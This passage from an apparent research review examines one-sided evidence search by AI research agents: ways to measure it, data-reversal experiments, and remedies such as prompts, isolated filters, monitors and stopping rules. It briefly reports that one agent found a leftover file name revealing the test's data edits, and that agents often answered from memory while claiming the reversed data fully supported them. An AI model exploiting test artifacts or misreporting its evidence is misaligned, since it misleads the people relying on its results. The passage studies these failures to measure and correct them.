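The agent should change its answer in only one of the four cases. But an agent that starts out 95% confident and reads the audit should become almost completely unsure, even though its best answer stays the same. An unchanged answer is therefore poor evidence that an agent ignored what it read, and the agent's confidence is more informative.

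Weak reports also add up. Eight independent reports, each as weak as the traders', should reduce 95% confidence to 43%. An agent that dismisses each report and returns to 95% before reading the next will stay at 95% however many it reads, even though each dismissal seems reasonable on its own.

Discounting evidence can protect an agent from bad sources. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents whose tools kept returning misleading feedback could do worse than agents that received no evidence. But models do not reliably identify which sources to discount. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes a large test by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which models distinguished reliable from unreliable sources at close to chance. The models relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

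*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) told models how often something happened, attributing the figure to sources of varying reliability, and then showed them outcomes. An ideal reasoner would give an unreliable source's figure less weight from the start and drop it once the outcomes contradicted it. Qwen3-32B did both, and Llama-3.1-8B did neither. Gemma-3-12B only gave the figure less weight at the start, and Qwen3-8B only dropped it later.

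The strength of a model's prior also depended on how the researchers measured it. When Llama-3.1-8B stated its estimate without having been given a figure, it behaved as if it had already seen 887 outcomes, so sixteen new ones would move the estimate less than 2% of the way towards the new data. When the same model generated further outcomes itself, its prior was equivalent to only 14 outcomes, so sixteen new ones would move its predictions more than halfway. Evidence can therefore have a large effect on a model's other behaviour while barely changing the belief it states.

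## Telling avoidance apart from other reasons for stopping

Even an unbiased agent can usually answer after reading a page that agrees with it and keep searching after one that disagrees, so this pattern doesn't prove that an agent searches only until it finds support.

### Why good news ends a search sooner

The earlier agent starts with a prior of 80%. If each page it reads changes the odds by a factor of three, one supporting page raises its confidence to 92% and one contrary page lowers it to 57%. If it answers once it is 90% sure of something, it will stop after the supporting page but not after the contrary one. It would need four contrary pages in a row to become 90% sure of the rival answer. The agent treats both sides alike, so the difference comes entirely from its starting belief.

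A fairer test compares how often the agent stops at a given level of confidence in its original answer with how often it stops at the same level of confidence in the rival. If it accepts the original at 90% confidence but keeps searching until it is 97% confident in the rival, its stopping is one-sided. This test will miss an agent whose confidence is itself biased. Players in the factory game shifted their beliefs too quickly towards the conclusion they wanted, so two equally confident players might have seen quite different evidence.

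Researchers can detect that bias by suggesting an answer without giving the agent any reason to believe it. The agent then starts at even odds, and one page of the same strength takes it to 75% in either direction, so an unbiased agent should stop equally often in both cases. Such a neutral suggestion is hard to make. Xiao and Yu presented theirs as coming from a user, and an agent might reasonably assume that users are usually right. If it starts at 2:1 for that reason, one page will take it to 86% confidence in the user's answer or only 60% in the rival, depending on which one the page supports.

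Telling the agent that the hypothesis was chosen by coin flip would remove the reason to trust it. But the agent may then have no attachment to the hypothesis, and we would learn little from a fair search about how the agent treats beliefs it learned in training. Studying those beliefs still requires the comparison at equal confidence.

Another check uses the size of the agent's changes in confidence. An unbiased agent's confidence should on average be the same after reading a page as before, because contrary pages are rarer but move the agent further. If the agent that starts at 80% ignored contrary pages, its confidence would rise to 88% on average. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. It uses many questions to measure whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change. The slope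 between starting belief and change should be zero for an unbiased reasoner, and a positive slope means that beliefs tend to harden.

They found widespread positive slopes in forecasting, debates about values and academic paper review. The models reasoned step by step or debated copies of themselves, so the result doesn't directly concern search. The score can also hide bias in an overconfident agent. If an agent says 95% when it is right only 80% of the time, unbiased evidence will lower its confidence on average, which could cancel the effect of a one-sided search.

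### Changing the data

None of these comparisons shows whether a particular answer depended on the evidence. Zhang and Li's *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) proves that a single run can't show this either. For any run, we can describe two agents that produce the same trace and answer from the original data but would respond differently if the data changed. Anyone who sees only the original run must give both agents the same score.

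The proof rules out certainty, though a trace can still be informative. If an agent writes that it is guessing from memory, it probably is. But to find out whether the evidence mattered, someone has to change it and run the agent again.

Zhang and Li did this with 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. They made three new versions of each dataset:

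- In the preserved version, they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the identifiers, which left the evidence intact.
- In the withdrawn version, they removed whatever the agent needed to answer the question.
- In the reversed version, they edited the data to support a different option.

For every version, the researchers recalculated a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that the edit had worked. During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name left inside a compressed file, so they passed every version, including the original, through the same program to hide the editing.

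One question asks which gene identified endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a hamstring tendon, and the answer is PECAM1. After the researchers deleted that gene from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that it was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". When they instead swapped PECAM1's values with those of PAX7, a muscle gene, the data supported PAX7, but the agents switched to it in only 5 of 16 runs.

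The researchers define evidence-grounded accuracy as the share of runs that pass three tests. The agent must answer correctly from the original data, change its answer or report the problem when the evidence is removed, and give the answer the reversed evidence supports when the evidence is reversed.

| Model | Right with the data (%) | Right without any data (%) | Followed reversed data (%) | Evidence-grounded accuracy (%) |
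|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

On average, the Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Random variation doesn't explain the gap, because the agents gave the same answer 98% of the time when the edit preserved the evidence. Haiku had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy despite being the least accurate, partly because it often changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn without saying that anything was missing. If a run has to report the missing evidence to get credit, every agent scores between 17% and 28%.

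The agents often noticed when data had been withdrawn. They typically spent longer on the withdrawn data (49 seconds, compared with 30 on the original), mostly confirming that something was missing. In 35% of these runs the Claude agents reported that the data couldn't settle the question, but in 84% of those they still gave the original answer, partly because the format required them to pick an option. When Zhang and Li added the option "insufficient data", the agents chose it in 57% of withdrawn runs and never when the data were intact.

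### Memory against data

To test whether the agents' prior knowledge was interfering with their use of the data, the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance. With data, it hardly changed (94% to 91%), so the agents could do the analysis. They followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%.

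This is good evidence that prior knowledge kept the agents from changing their answers, though hiding the names also removed other clues about what the genes do. One comparison in the main experiment fits this explanation less well, because the agents followed reversed data slightly more often on questions they could answer without data (62%) than on the others (57%). But that comparison was between different questions, while the renaming experiment used the same questions with the names changed.

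Sticking with prior knowledge can be reasonable. In one reversed dataset, Sonnet found that RHO, a gene known to be active in the rods of the eye, was most active in the cones. It concluded that the column was mislabelled and answered "rods". Its suspicion was justified, because the researchers had moved the values. Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might distrust such data, but point out that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Even when the reversed data looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, the agents followed it only 67% of the time.

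These results don't establish avoidance, because the reversals always went against the correct answer, which the agents usually knew. A test for avoidance would need reversals in both directions, to see whether an agent follows new data more readily when the data supports what the agent already believes.

Having a language model read the traces doesn't replace changing the data. Zhang and Li asked Opus 5.5 to grade runs against the original answers, as benchmarks often do. When one run followed the reversed data and the other didn't, it preferred the first only 12% of the time. This rose to 83% when they told it that matching the expected answer wasn't enough. The agents' own reports also gave evidence, since Claude agents that followed a reversal claimed full support from the data in 84% of runs, compared with 13% for those that kept the original answer.

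Editing the evidence is also a useful way to test search agents. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), the agent correctly kept its answer 92% of the time when an edit only reworded the evidence, but responded correctly only 69% of the time when the edit changed what the evidence supported. *Search-G1* (2026) cautions that while an unchanged answer shows that the agent depended little on the edited fact, a changed answer may mean that the agent copied the new text or that the edit confused it.

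### A test for research agents

Researchers could combine these methods into one test of a research agent. It would need four things:

- Mirrored document sets, in which each source supports one answer in half of the runs and the rival answer in the other half.
- A record of which pages on each side surfaced, which the agent opened and which affected its answer.
- The agent's confidence before it searches and after each result, asked for on a separate copy of the conversation, as Zhang and colleagues did in their experiments with a broken search tool.
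- Several budgets, to separate a shortage of tool calls from a preference for one side.

Imagine 100 towns that have each closed a street to cars. In every town, the county statistics office and the local newspaper have each studied whether the closure harmed the shops, and they disagree. Either publisher's report is three times as likely to be right as wrong, whether or not there was harm. The user's message mentions both answers and says that a coin flip picked one as the starting hypothesis. The page titles reveal the reports' conclusions but not their figures. The agent can make four tool calls.

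Each town appears in all four combinations of the coin's choice and the office's finding, which makes 400 runs. All the results below are invented too:

| The coin picked | The office found | Opened the office's page (%) | Opened the newspaper's page (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | No harm | 90 | 50 |
| No harm | Harm | 70 | 70 |
| Harm | No harm | 70 | 70 |
| Harm | Harm | 90 | 50 |

Across the four rows, the agent opened the office's page 80% of the time and the newspaper's 60%, a 20-point preference for the official source. It also opened 80% of the pages that agreed with the coin and 60% of those that disagreed. Only this second gap could be avoidance. With 400 pages of each kind, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points. In the top row, the two preferences add up to a 40-point gap, and a researcher who ran only that row might attribute all of it to avoidance.

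Even if the gap had been close to zero, the researcher would have needed to check how large an effect the test could have missed before concluding that the agent was unbiased. Xiao and Yu decided beforehand to treat two conditions as equivalent only if they could rule out a difference of 5 points. When they tested how a wrong suggestion affected accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5 met this standard. Sonnet 5 narrowly missed it, although it showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

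Next, the researcher doubles the budget to eight calls. If the agent now opens 78% of the disagreeing pages and still 80% of the agreeing ones, it had been leaving the disagreeing pages until last and running out of calls. If it still opens only 60% of the disagreeing pages and finishes with calls to spare, a shortage of calls doesn't explain why it opens fewer of them.

To study what happens after reading, the researcher hides the conclusions from the titles, so that the agent can't choose pages by which side they support. Suppose the copy is 67% confident in the coin's answer before searching. After an agreeing page this rises to 86%, and after a disagreeing page the copy is 60% confident in the rival. Each page changed the odds by a factor of three, as it should, so the gap between 86% and 60% isn't a sign of biased reading. It arises because the copy treated the coin as evidence, which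 the researcher can tell only by asking for its confidence before the search.

An agent that is 86% confident should stop more often than one that is 60% confident, so the researcher looks only at moments when the copy is between 80% and 90% sure of either answer. If the agent stops at 45% of these moments when the coin's answer is ahead and at 25% when the rival is ahead, its stopping is one-sided. The moments should also have the same number of calls remaining, as in the time-matched contrast, because becoming confident in the rival usually takes more pages.

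Finally, the researcher can test whether a page affected the answer by replaying part of a run. *Bridge Evidence* deleted one document that an agent had read, kept everything before that point, and let the agent continue. The researcher would instead replace a page with its mirror image, which would support the coin's answer in some runs and contradict it in others. If the agent starts with equal confidence in both cases but changes its answer in 70% of runs when the new page supports the coin's answer and 40% when the page contradicts it, the agent is using agreeable evidence more readily.

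The replay should also record the agent's next query. *Bridge Evidence* found that about 36% of the documents its agent read helped the search even though they didn't help a model answer the question directly. One such passage named a governor of Hawaii, and the agent needed the name to look up the governor's party. A researcher who checked only whether each page contained the answer would have dismissed the passage as useless.

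### Snippets, echoes and stated confidence

Counting opened pages can miss what an agent learned from a title or snippet. In the invented towns, the titles have to show which side each page supports, or the agent couldn't prefer one side. An agent may therefore skip a page because it has already learned enough from the title. Asking the copy for its confidence after the results appear, but before the agent opens a page, would help detect this. If a contrary title lowers the copy's confidence, the agent has taken in some of the evidence without opening the page.

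Researchers who count the pages an agent's searches return can mistake repetition of the user's words for a preference. In Xiao and Yu's experiments, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's searches that returned mostly pages supporting the suggested name rose from 40% to 84% after the user suggested a wrong name. But Luna was also copying that name into its queries, so the rise doesn't establish a preference. Naming both answers in every prompt reduces this problem. Researchers could also write the documents so that pages supporting either answer use the same words.

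Mirrored documents may not be equally strong evidence. A council that admits its own scheme did harm is more convincing than a traders' association that complains about it, so swapping their conclusions also changes the strength of the evidence. The invented test therefore uses publishers with no stake in the result. Researchers could also show each page on its own to a fresh copy of the model and measure how much the page changes the model's confidence.

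Stated confidence is the weakest part of the test, because evidence can change a model's other behaviour while barely changing the belief it states. Zhang and colleagues only compare confidence reports from the same model. In an invented world, researchers can also calculate how confident the agent should be, given the pages it has read, and check whether its stopping looks one-sided by that measure too.

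### Sources the agent has not seen

Even a complete record of what an agent read can't show whether it stopped too soon. In *GraphEcho*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had agents explore networks of linked notes about fictional claims, usually with up to six moves. One network has five routes to a single study that supports the claim, while another has five separate supporting studies. Each network also has one study that refutes the claim.

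The smaller of two networks contains one study supporting a claim and one opposing it. The larger contains four more supporting studies. An agent that stops after reading one study on each side has the same evidence in both networks. "Mixed" is the right verdict in the smaller network, but in the larger one the agent should have found that the evidence favours the claim. Because no analysis of what the agent read can distinguish the two cases, Wang and colleagues measure source recall, the share of the available independent sources that an agent reaches.

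Counting visits would be misleading, because several routes can lead to the same study. All four untrained agents revisited sources more often when the researchers added routes to the supporting study. Qwen3-4B also had trouble telling copies from new evidence when it only read them. Its confidence in a claim was 87.5% with one route to one study, 95.0% with five routes to that study, and 95.4% with five separate studies.

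Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B to find distinct sources and avoid repetition. Its accuracy rose by 41.5 percentage points and it repeated itself far less. But in the network with six studies, it reached only about a third of them, compared with more than four-fifths before training. Someone checking only for repetition would have missed how much evidence the trained agent left unread.

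Researchers need to calculate recall separately for supporting and contrary sources, because low recall can indicate avoidance only if it is lower for one side. Nobody has a complete list of either kind of source on the live web. A practical substitute is to run several agents many times with different seeded hypotheses, pool every relevant page that any of them finds, and measure how much of each side's pool each run finds. The pool will still lack any page that none of the agents searched for.

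## Correcting one-sided search

A researcher who knows where an agent loses contrary evidence can change the agent's instructions, what it sees when it judges a result, who decides when it stops, or the model itself. Instructions are the easiest to change because doing so requires no new software or training.

### Telling the agent to look for contrary evidence

Xiao and Yu added one sentence to the instructions of six models in the runs where a user suggested the wrong author. One version told the agent to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The questions, documents and limit of eight tool calls stayed the same.

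The table shows how each instruction changed the results, in percentage points. "Opened" is the share of runs in which the agent opened a contrary document.

| Model | Search against the answer: opened | Search against the answer: accuracy | Open both sides: opened | Open both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
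| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Telling Sol to search for evidence against its answer recovered nearly all of the 42 points it had lost because of the wrong suggestion. Telling it to open pages on both sides recovered only half, probably because an agent can apply that instruction only to names it has already seen. If every search returns pages about Maren Corvane, the agent can follow the instruction without ever coming across Dagny Vantiel.

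The instruction raised GLM-5's accuracy by more than the wrong suggestion had lowered it, though the model opened hardly any more contrary documents. GLM-5 had already been opening them, so the instruction must have changed how it used them. The instruction may also have made GLM-5 more willing to commit to an answer, since the model had declined to choose in about a fifth of runs with or without the suggestion.

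MiniMax opened more contrary documents and became less accurate. Its main problem had been rejecting evidence after opening it, so there was little reason to expect opening more documents to help, but that doesn't explain why its accuracy fell. Perhaps an agent told to doubt its leading answer also doubts it when that answer is right.

That possibility matters because Xiao and Yu tested these instructions only with wrong suggestions, in tests they describe as exploratory. When the user is right, an agent given the same sentence looks for the later records that credit the wrong author, and it may abandon a correct answer. Anyone adding the sentence to a real product would need to know how often that happens.

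Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two prompts from psychology for their number game. The Dual-Goal prompt labels triples DAX or MED, as Tweney and colleagues did, and the model must state a rule for each label every turn. The Think-in-Opposites prompt tells the model to pick one feature of an example and propose a triple that is opposite in that respect. Given 12, −36, −36, a model might notice that the last two numbers are equal and try 2, 4, 6. If that also fits the hidden rule, the equality probably doesn't matter.

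Jhaveri and colleagues report that the prompts raised the share of games solved from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the average for the six settings with step-by-step reasoning. In the five settings without it, Think-in-Opposites raised the average from 19% to 25%, and Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-32B fell from 33% to 10% under Dual-Goal, perhaps because stating two rules at once is hard without working them out first.

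The prompts also made most of the reasoning models write more. Across the five with published figures, Think-in-Opposites increased the text per turn by 17% and Dual-Goal increased it by 38%.

It isn't clear that the models improved because they tried harder to prove themselves wrong. With Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B solved 59% of games instead of 50%, but its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37. The prompt also explains how to interpret the result of an opposite test, which may help as much as the choice of test.

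### Judging results without the history

If an agent judges a search less well because the search seems to be its own, a separate model call can judge it instead. Zhang and colleagues, who built the IBIS benchmark, used this idea in NIS-Agent, a research agent in which a manager plans the work and sends a searcher to collect information. Separate calls that don't see the full history make two of their decisions.

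The first is a filter that chooses which pages to open. It receives only the task, the query and the search results, and it rewrites the query if nothing looks relevant.

The second is a check on the final answer. One call turns the manager's log into a numbered chain of inferences, each citing the facts or earlier steps it depends on. Another call examines each inference on its own. In one example, the question is which fruits in a painting were also on an ocean liner's breakfast menu in 1949. The step "pears and bananas appear in both" cites the list of fruits in the painting and the menu, and the checker sees only those. Its comments go back to the manager, which can overrule them.

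On IBIS, GPT-4.1 with the filter searched again in 87% of cases with irrelevant results, up from 20% when it judged the results during its own search. GPT-4o rose from 4% to 72% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 66% to 76%. All six models still opened a page in more than 90% of cases where one was relevant. Part of the improvement may come from the filter having a narrower job than an agent, rather than from removing the history. But in a small test on 50 questions with GPT-4o, a filter that kept the history reduced the average number of searches from 9.8 to 8.9, while one without the history reduced it to 7.6.

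The researchers then removed parts of the system and ran it on the 165 GAIA questions, again with GPT-4o:

| Version | Questions right |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 102 |
| Without the filter | 98 |
| With the chain of inferences but no check of each step | 97 |
| Without the chain or the check | 94 |

Each part adds only a few correct answers in a single run, which could easily be chance. The evidence for the complete system is stronger. It beat the agent it was based on by 6 to 11 percentage points in four comparisons across two models and two benchmarks. It also used 33% fewer tokens on GAIA, mostly because it read less text. Other remedies that change how an agent searches usually make it do more work.

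The isolated filter sometimes discards a page whose snippet looks unpromising, as with the company report whose key figure was deep in the text. It would also do little about a belief that doesn't come from the history. For example, a user's wrong suggestion is part of the task, so the filter receives it too.

The final check has a different weakness because it tests each inference only against the facts that inference cites. If the manager ignored the traders' figures, no step would cite them, and every step could still pass. To catch this, the checker would need to see the omitted evidence.

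### Making the agent stop

An agent can also leave the decision to stop searching to a fixed rule. In their experiments with a broken search tool, Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that the agent should answer after judging five results in a row useless. In one condition, they put the rule in the prompt. In another, the harness (the program that runs the agent) enforced it by removing every option except answering. They compared both with the prompt described earlier, which states the budget and lets the agent answer from memory.

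The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over six situations: the tool always worked, never worked, failed for the first one, two or three results, or broke at the third result.

| Model | No help | Rule stated | Rule enforced | Budget stated | Budget stated and rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 20.6 | 23.7 | 32.8 | 37.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.8 | 31.2 | 33.7 |
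| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 43.9 | 47.4 | 46.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 | 52.6 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 57.8 |

Stating the rule had little effect, and only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it even partly. The three smallest models didn't stop in response to a running count of their useless results either. Enforcing the rule helped all four models and raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 50.1% to 59.8%.

Telling the models their budget often worked as well as enforcing the rule, but it used more searches because the smaller models mostly waited until their last action to answer. With double the budget, these models made roughly twice as many calls to a broken tool and answered no more questions correctly. Under the enforced rule, doubling the budget did not change when they answered.

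The enforced rule needs three to five extra model calls per question to ask whether each result was useful. The harness can avoid most of these calls by looking for that judgement in the agent's reasoning, which worked about as well for three of the four models. The rule's limit of five was also chosen for this experiment. If a tool recovers after four or five failures, the rule can make the agent give up just before the tool starts working.

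The rule can only shorten a search, so it helps agents that search too long but not those that answer after reading one page that supports their view. Qwen2.5-7B, which often answered too early, gained only 4.5 points from the enforced rule.

The rule could even make one-sided search worse. Suppose an agent believes that closing Harbour Street did no harm and dismisses five reports from traders as useless because it thinks traders always complain. The harness would then make it answer, and it would probably give the answer it started with. This problem couldn't arise in these experiments because the results judged useless really were useless.

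Disabling the failing tool is a gentler option, since the agent can still look elsewhere. When the researchers tried this with a second search tool available, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B switched tools in response to the run of useless results. When the failing tool was not disabled, Llama-3.1-8B had switched by its fourth action on only 17% of questions.

### Keeping the agent from stopping too soon

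An agent that decides how much evidence is enough after it has started reading can require less evidence when the findings are favorable. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang et al., 2026) describes a business research system in which each agent writes down what it needs to find before it searches. For example, an agent studying a customer's organization might need to find the relevant teams, key roles, reporting lines and decision-makers. It then searches until it judges that it has met these requirements.

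The system wrote sales reports on ten customers, and the researchers scored them against a checklist of 124 questions. The reports answered 82% of the questions well enough to be useful in a sales meeting with the conditions, compared with 74% without them. The conditions required 45% more tool calls but increased the time only from 43 to 47 minutes, because the system runs independent searches at the same time.

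This is decent evidence that fixed conditions prevent early stopping, though ten customers is a small sample. It is weaker evidence that they prevent one-sided search, because the checklist rewards coverage rather than balance. An agent could meet a condition such as "find the effect on trade" using the council's reports alone. A better condition for Harbour Street would be "find takings figures from someone other than the council". The agent also decides for itself whether it has met its conditions, so a biased agent could still be satisfied too easily.

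Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, give that decision to a separate program. Their agent tried to improve a model that predicts how much land burns in different regions of the world. When the agent finished, a monitor sent a summary of the evidence to another language model acting as a judge. The monitor could then reject the agent's choice or reopen the search.

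They first added a paragraph to the prompt encouraging the agent to borrow ideas from other fields. The agent combined ideas sooner but still stopped after one shallow pass. In one run, the monitor made the agent continue through combinations it hadn't tried, although the agent ended up keeping the original model. In another, the monitor blocked the agent from stopping at an improvement too small to distinguish from noise.

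The monitor also caught a drop in performance that an average had hidden. Two candidate models had almost the same overall score, 0.6774 and 0.6767, but the first model's score for boreal forests had fallen by 0.086 and the second's by only 0.004. The judge rejected the first model, and the run accepted the second despite its lower overall score.

Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that a prompt can't replace the monitor, because a prompt has no effect once the agent has finished. That seems right, but they report a handful of runs rather than averages, so we don't know how often the monitor improves the result. The judge was also the same model as the agent, so it may have shared the agent's beliefs about the subject, even though it hadn't produced the work it was judging.

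### Giving the agent accurate odds

As in the earlier example, an overconfident agent will skip tests worth running, even if it follows the right stopping rule. Correcting its confidence would address this directly.

Ding and colleagues call their version of this Calibrate-Then-Act. They estimate the relevant probabilities separately and put them in the prompt, so the model only has to decide what to do with them. For factual questions, they asked Qwen3-8B how confident it was that it could answer without searching. Its stated confidence was off by 62 percentage points on average. Fitting a correction on questions with known answers reduced the error to 3 points.

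Each search in their test multiplies the reward for a right answer by a discount, γ. The agent should search when

p(right after searching) × γ ≥ p(right without searching)

The model was right 58% of the time when it always searched. If γ is 0.5, searching is therefore worth 0.29, and the model should search only when its chance of being right without searching is below 29%.

In the box-opening game described earlier, telling the model the probabilities made its play nearly optimal, but only when it could reason step by step. Without reasoning, it played optimally in only 20% of cases even when it knew the probabilities. The gains on more realistic tasks were much smaller. The average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293 on factual questions, and from 0.229 to 0.240 on a coding task where the model could test its assumptions about a file.

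Ordinary reinforcement learning helped more on the coding task, raising the reward to 0.259, and adding the probabilities brought it to 0.268. The model trained with the probabilities adapted to the price of tests, while the one trained without them always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, even when tests were relatively expensive.

The correction needs questions with known answers that resemble the questions the agent will face. It also affects only whether the agent searches, so an agent with perfectly accurate confidence could still write every query around the answer it already favours.

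### Training the model

Training can teach an agent to stop when it has enough evidence rather than when the conversation gets long. In CaRT, Liu and colleagues use pairs of nearly identical doctor-patient conversations. They find an exchange that raised the diagnostic model's success rate by at least 50% and label the conversation up to that point "stop". They then replace that last exchange with a different question and answer that lowers the success rate below 30%, and label the new version "continue". Both versions have the same number of exchanges, so a model can't tell them apart by counting exchanges. GPT-4o also writes a reason for each decision, and the model is trained on those reasons too.

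The trained model chose better stopping points than the untrained model, a model with ordinary fine-tuning, or a rule that stops after a fixed number of questions. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which weren't in its training data. The paired conversations contributed more than the written reasons. In a separate test of classifying whether conversations contained enough information to stop, the untrained model was right 57% of the time, the one trained on pairs alone 85%, and the one trained on pairs and reasons 66%. Liu and colleagues suspect that training on pairs alone made the model fit this kind of example too closely.

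The method takes a lot of work to prepare, because someone has to measure the success rate at many points in every conversation. Researchers could adapt it to one-sided search by making pairs of examples in which the evidence is equally strong but supports opposite answers, and labelling both with the same decision. If the agent started with no reason to favour either answer, it would learn to make the same decision whichever answer the evidence supported. No published study appears to have tested this.

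To train models to choose better tests, Jhaveri and colleagues recorded the tests that a teacher model proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then trained a model to propose the same tests under the ordinary prompt. The training set had 72,000 examples, including tests from games that the teacher never solved. Qwen3 models trained on their own examples solved about as many games as they had with the Think-in-Opposites prompt. When Qwen3-8B was trained on examples from the larger Qwen3-32B, its success rate almost tripled.

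Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. In one, borrowed from child psychology, the player has to work out which objects switch on a machine and by what rule. The trained models did better on this task than they had before training, but not as well as models given a version of the prompt written for it.

The researchers also gave the models competition maths problems, with up to five more attempts after a wrong answer. Training on the number game raised Qwen3-8B's final score from 33% to 60% on one set of problems and from 30% to 40% on another. The larger Qwen3-32B improved by only 7 and 2 points, which could be chance. These scores include problems solved at the first attempt, so they don't measure correction alone. The models were also told that their answer was wrong, whereas a search agent has to discover this from what it reads.

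Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to avoid inertia by rewarding it for making the right decision after its first search. On IBIS, the model searched again after irrelevant results about as often when the first search seemed to be its own (67%) as when it didn't (69%). However, its training examples were built the same way as IBIS, so this test favours it. Running inside NIS-Agent, the model answered 63.6% of the GAIA questions correctly, slightly more than GPT-4o.

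### A score that allows stopping at any time

An agent that reviews its evidence after every page has many chances to stop when the evidence happens to favor its conclusion. Suppose it looks up towns at random to show that closing a street usually lowers takings, when takings are in fact equally likely to rise or fall. If the agent decides in advance how many towns to check, an ordinary significance test keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%. If it instead runs the test after every town and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is almost 10% within twenty towns and keeps rising as it checks more.

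Statisticians can avoid this with e-values, which work like the winnings from a fair bet. The agent starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 1.5 for each town where takings fell and by 0.5 for each town where they rose. If rises and falls are equally likely, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, so the final score is on average no higher than 1, whatever rule the agent uses for stopping.

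Suppose the agent stops as soon as its score reaches 20. If the score reached 20 more than 5% of the time, its average would be above 1, which is impossible. So the agent can check the score after every town, stop at any point, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

In exchange, it needs more evidence than a significance test planned for exactly five towns, which would need only five falls. Eight falls in a row bring the score to 25.6, but seven bring it only to 17.1.

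*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system in which language model agents work out what should be true if a hypothesis is correct, design tests that could refute it, and run them on data. POPPER combines the results as e-values, so it can add tests one at a time while still controlling the rate of false alarms.

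The guarantee has conditions that an ordinary web search breaks. The agent has to choose its multipliers before it sees each result, count every town it checks, and check a fair sample of towns. If it searches for "takings down after street closed to cars", its first eight pages could take the score past 20 even if closures make no difference. E-values therefore protect against stopping at a convenient point, but not against one-sided queries. They also protect only against wrongly confirming the hypothesis, so the agent needs a second score to guard against wrongly confirming the rival answer.

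### Which remedy for which failure

The right remedy depends on where the agent loses the evidence, and researchers have tested only some of the possible matches:

| What goes wrong | Remedy | Has anyone tested the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary evidence never surfaces | Tell the agent to search against its leading answer | Yes, with large gains for Luna and Sol |
| The agent sees it but doesn't open it | The same instruction | Yes, with a large gain for Qwen3-Next |
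| The agent opens it but doesn't use it | The same instruction, or a separate check of each inference | Partly: the instruction helped GLM-5 and harmed MiniMax, and nobody has tried the check on ignored evidence |
| The agent follows irrelevant results | A filter that can't see the history | Yes, on IBIS and GAIA |
| The agent stops too soon | Conditions fixed in advance, an outside monitor, accurate odds or CaRT | Yes for early stopping in general, but not for stopping before contrary evidence |
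| The agent stops at a lucky moment | E-values | Proved when their conditions hold, but not tested on open web search |
| The agent keeps using a broken tool | An enforced limit on useless results | Yes, on several models and two kinds of task |

Even the matches marked "yes" for contrary evidence come from one set of experiments in small fictional worlds. Xiao and Yu regard choosing a remedy by stage as a hypothesis that needs wider testing.

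Searching too long and stopping too early also need opposite remedies. Conditions fixed in advance could keep an agent searching for takings figures that nobody published, while a limit on useless results could stop it just before it finds figures that were published. A system could use the conditions to decide when the agent may stop and the limit to decide when it must try another source. If the agent then ran out of sources, it could report which conditions it had failed to meet, so the user would know the traders' side was missing.
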